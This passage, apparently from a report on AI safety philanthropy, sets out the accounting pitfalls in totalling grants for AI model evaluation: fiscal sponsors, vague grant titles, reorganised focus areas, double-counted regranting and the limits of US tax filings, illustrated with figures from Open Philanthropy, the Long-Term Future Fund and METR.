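A project without legal status can receive money through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts grants on its behalf. The lists don't consistently show whether the project or the sponsor is the recipient. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (EVF, May 2024)* lists a $23,153,562 grant under the Centre's name, although the money went to its sponsor, the Effective Ventures Foundation. Longterm Wiki's entry for a $288,000 grant, *Effective Ventures Foundation — AI Safety Communications Centre*, names the same sponsor first and the project second.

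A count of evaluation grants can be too low because some projects are listed under a sponsor's name. One of the benchmark grants, for $517,693, went to Cambridge in America, a US charity that raises money for the University of Cambridge. Searching the recipients for "University of Cambridge" would miss it.

The count can also be too high if the sponsor itself tests models. Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid $40,000 through FAR AI for two researchers to turn their interpretability work into academic papers. Counting this grant as support for FAR AI would add interpretability money to the wide count. A larger error could come from SecureBio, the receiving charity for SecureDNA's $1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Assigning that money to SecureBio would raise the fund's wide count for 2025 by 45%, from $3.35 million to $4.85 million.

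Sorting by project avoids both errors. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe two grants paid through Ashgro, one for AI safety websites and the other for Robert Miles's videos. Sorting by sponsor would combine them into $220,905 for Ashgro, without showing what either grant was for.

### Vague purposes

Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* includes a September 2016 note saying that detailed write-ups would no longer be the default. Most grants still had a page with a brief summary, but Coefficient Giving dates that practice from 2012 to mid-2025. Entries for later grants may contain little more than a title. In its guidance for grantees, the funder still promises to outline each grant's purpose and the reasons for it, so either some entries contain more or the guidance is out of date.

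Vague titles usually make evaluation totals too low. The loss of summaries affects only the later grants, so it could also make the decline after 2024 look steeper than it was. The size of these effects depends on how an evaluation grant is defined. Apollo's grant, titled "General Support", is about 10% of the named evaluation money for 2024. General support to Epoch and Palisade makes up about half of the wide count for 2025.

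A specific title can be ambiguous too. Open Philanthropy listed $223,000 for an "LLM Misuse Database" by Lee Foster. The database could be an evaluation if it records how models respond to harmful requests, but not if it records how people have misused them.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual grantees and removed some names from older pages. It continued to publish the amount and focus area, so the money still counts toward the total, even if readers can't tell what it paid for.

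### Renamed and reorganized focus areas

Filtering by only the old name for AI grants makes recent totals too low, but that error is easy to fix. Grants that may have moved between categories are harder to account for.

Open Philanthropy filed many training and community grants under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, so counts of its AI grants left them out. Despite its title, Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy AI Grant Database* is a March 2026 copy of Coefficient Giving's funds page. None of the 13 funds it lists has "capacity building" in its name. Longterm Wiki's copy of the Navigating Transformative AI fund's page lists the program director for capacity building as one of the fund's four leaders. The AI fund may therefore include grants that the old AI focus area didn't.

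Adding such grants to the total makes the evaluation share too low compared with earlier years. Four capacity-building grants for technical training and research in 2024, totaling $5.05 million, would lower that year's share from 50% to 45% if Open Philanthropy's $50 million total for technical research didn't already include them. Also adding the Centre for Effective Altruism's $23.15 million grant would lower the share to 32%, although the funder could just as well have moved that grant to its fund for effective giving and careers.

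### Counting regranted money twice

In August 2023, EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 that the public donated to the Long-Term Future Fund. The offer was for up to $3.5 million over six months. By 21 December, donors had given the $1.75 million needed to claim all of it.

The fund then had $5.25 million to give away. Once it had spent the money, adding its grants to Open Philanthropy's would produce this result:

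| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's list: matching money for the fund | $3.50M |
| Long-Term Future Fund's list: grants paid for with the match | $3.50M |
| Long-Term Future Fund's list: grants paid for with public donations | $1.75M |
| **Sum of the two lists** | **$8.75M** |
| Matching money counted twice | −$3.50M |
| **Corrected total** | **$5.25M** |

The uncorrected sum is 67% too high. It is better to remove Open Philanthropy's entry, because the Long-Term Future Fund's list shows what the final grants were for.

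Removing it is harder in practice, because Open Philanthropy's database doesn't list the $3.5 million separately. One entry combines two grants to EA Funds, totaling $5,026,513, for the Long-Term Future Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and operating expenses. The entry doesn't mention the match, but the amount is consistent with it. The Infrastructure Fund had claimed about $1.3 million in matching money by late December. Adding the $3.5 million makes $4.8 million, which leaves about $227,000 for further matching and expenses.

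Two other entries have the same problem. Open Philanthropy lists another $3.15 million for the two funds and their expenses, and $7,783,000 over two years for regranting by both. The three entries total $15.96 million. Without a split between the funds, we know only that the Long-Term Future Fund's share was between $3.5 million and about $14.4 million, assuming the first entry contains the match.

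The same dollar can appear on even more lists. The Long-Term Future Fund also raised money on the Manifund platform. Linchuan Zhang reported in a comment on Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund had passed on both those donations and Open Philanthropy's matching money. If someone gave $1 there and Open Philanthropy added $2, the fund could make $3 in grants. Adding the lists from Manifund, Open Philanthropy and the fund would give $6, twice the real amount.

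The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also supported the Long-Term Future Fund. This money probably didn't qualify for the match, because Open Philanthropy excluded funders that seemed to give more than $20 million a year to related causes. But it still needs the same correction. Without it, a $500,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, would make the combined total $500,000 too high.

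Counting Open Philanthropy's grants to EA Funds twice lowers the evaluation share only slightly. They aren't evaluation grants, so the error inflates only the total. Adding $3.5 million to a total of $100 million, for example, would lower an evaluation share of 20% to 19.3%. A count limited to Open Philanthropy's AI focus area avoids the error, because the funder filed these grants under community building.

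Duplicate listings can cause a far larger error. For example, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both list $23,153,562 for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Adding their databases together would double-count every grant that appears in both.

### What tax filings can check

US tax filings offer a partial check because donors and recipients report separately. A private foundation lists the grants it paid during the year on Form 990-PF. A charity reports its total contributions on Form 990, but the public version doesn't name the donors.

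METR is a good test case because it's a stand-alone charity. It reported $13.60 million in contributions on its 2024 filing. The three funders' lists for that year account for only $204,000 of this, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so about $13.4 million came from other sources or from earlier awards.

Earlier awards can't explain most of the difference. The largest was the $3,247,000 recommended in early 2023 for METR's predecessor at the Alignment Research Center. Even if the Center had passed all of it to METR in 2024, about $10.1 million would remain unexplained. The filing therefore shows that the three lists are badly incomplete for METR.

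The filing can't show how much of the rest came from the Audacious Project's donors and how much from governments or others. It may also count income before the money arrives, because a charity may have to record a donor's multi-year pledge as income in the year the pledge is made.

Grants are harder to check from the donor's side because Coefficient Giving generally doesn't pay them itself. It recommends them to its own grantmaking entity or to outside partners, including the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. No single filing covers all of these. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation also manages money for many other donors, and had $3.4 billion in expenses in 2024, according to Siviq, a site that displays tax filings. Its filing can confirm that an organization received a grant, but not who recommended it.

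A December award may appear in the next year's filing because payment often comes weeks after formal approval. In 2024, the median delay ranged from 22 days for US nonprofits other than universities to 76 days for foreign universities.

A grant's stated purpose often does not show what the money was for. OpenGrants' *Grants paid by The Branscomb Family Foundation*, which reproduces the filings of a foundation unconnected with AI safety, lists the purpose of the foundation's latest grants only as "CHARITABLE". The site also has to infer some recipients' identities from their names.

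Filings also appear late. A charity whose financial year ends in December must file by mid-May but can extend the deadline to mid-November. METR could therefore file for 2025 as late as November 2026, and public copies can take longer to appear.

This check won't work for many evaluation grants. Universities received at least $11.8 million (62%) of the $18.9 million traced to the benchmark call. A university that files a Form 990 reports contributions for the whole institution, so a benchmark grant can't be separated from the total. Apollo's early donations went through Rethink Priorities, and Apollo's new public benefit corporation won't have to file a Form 990.
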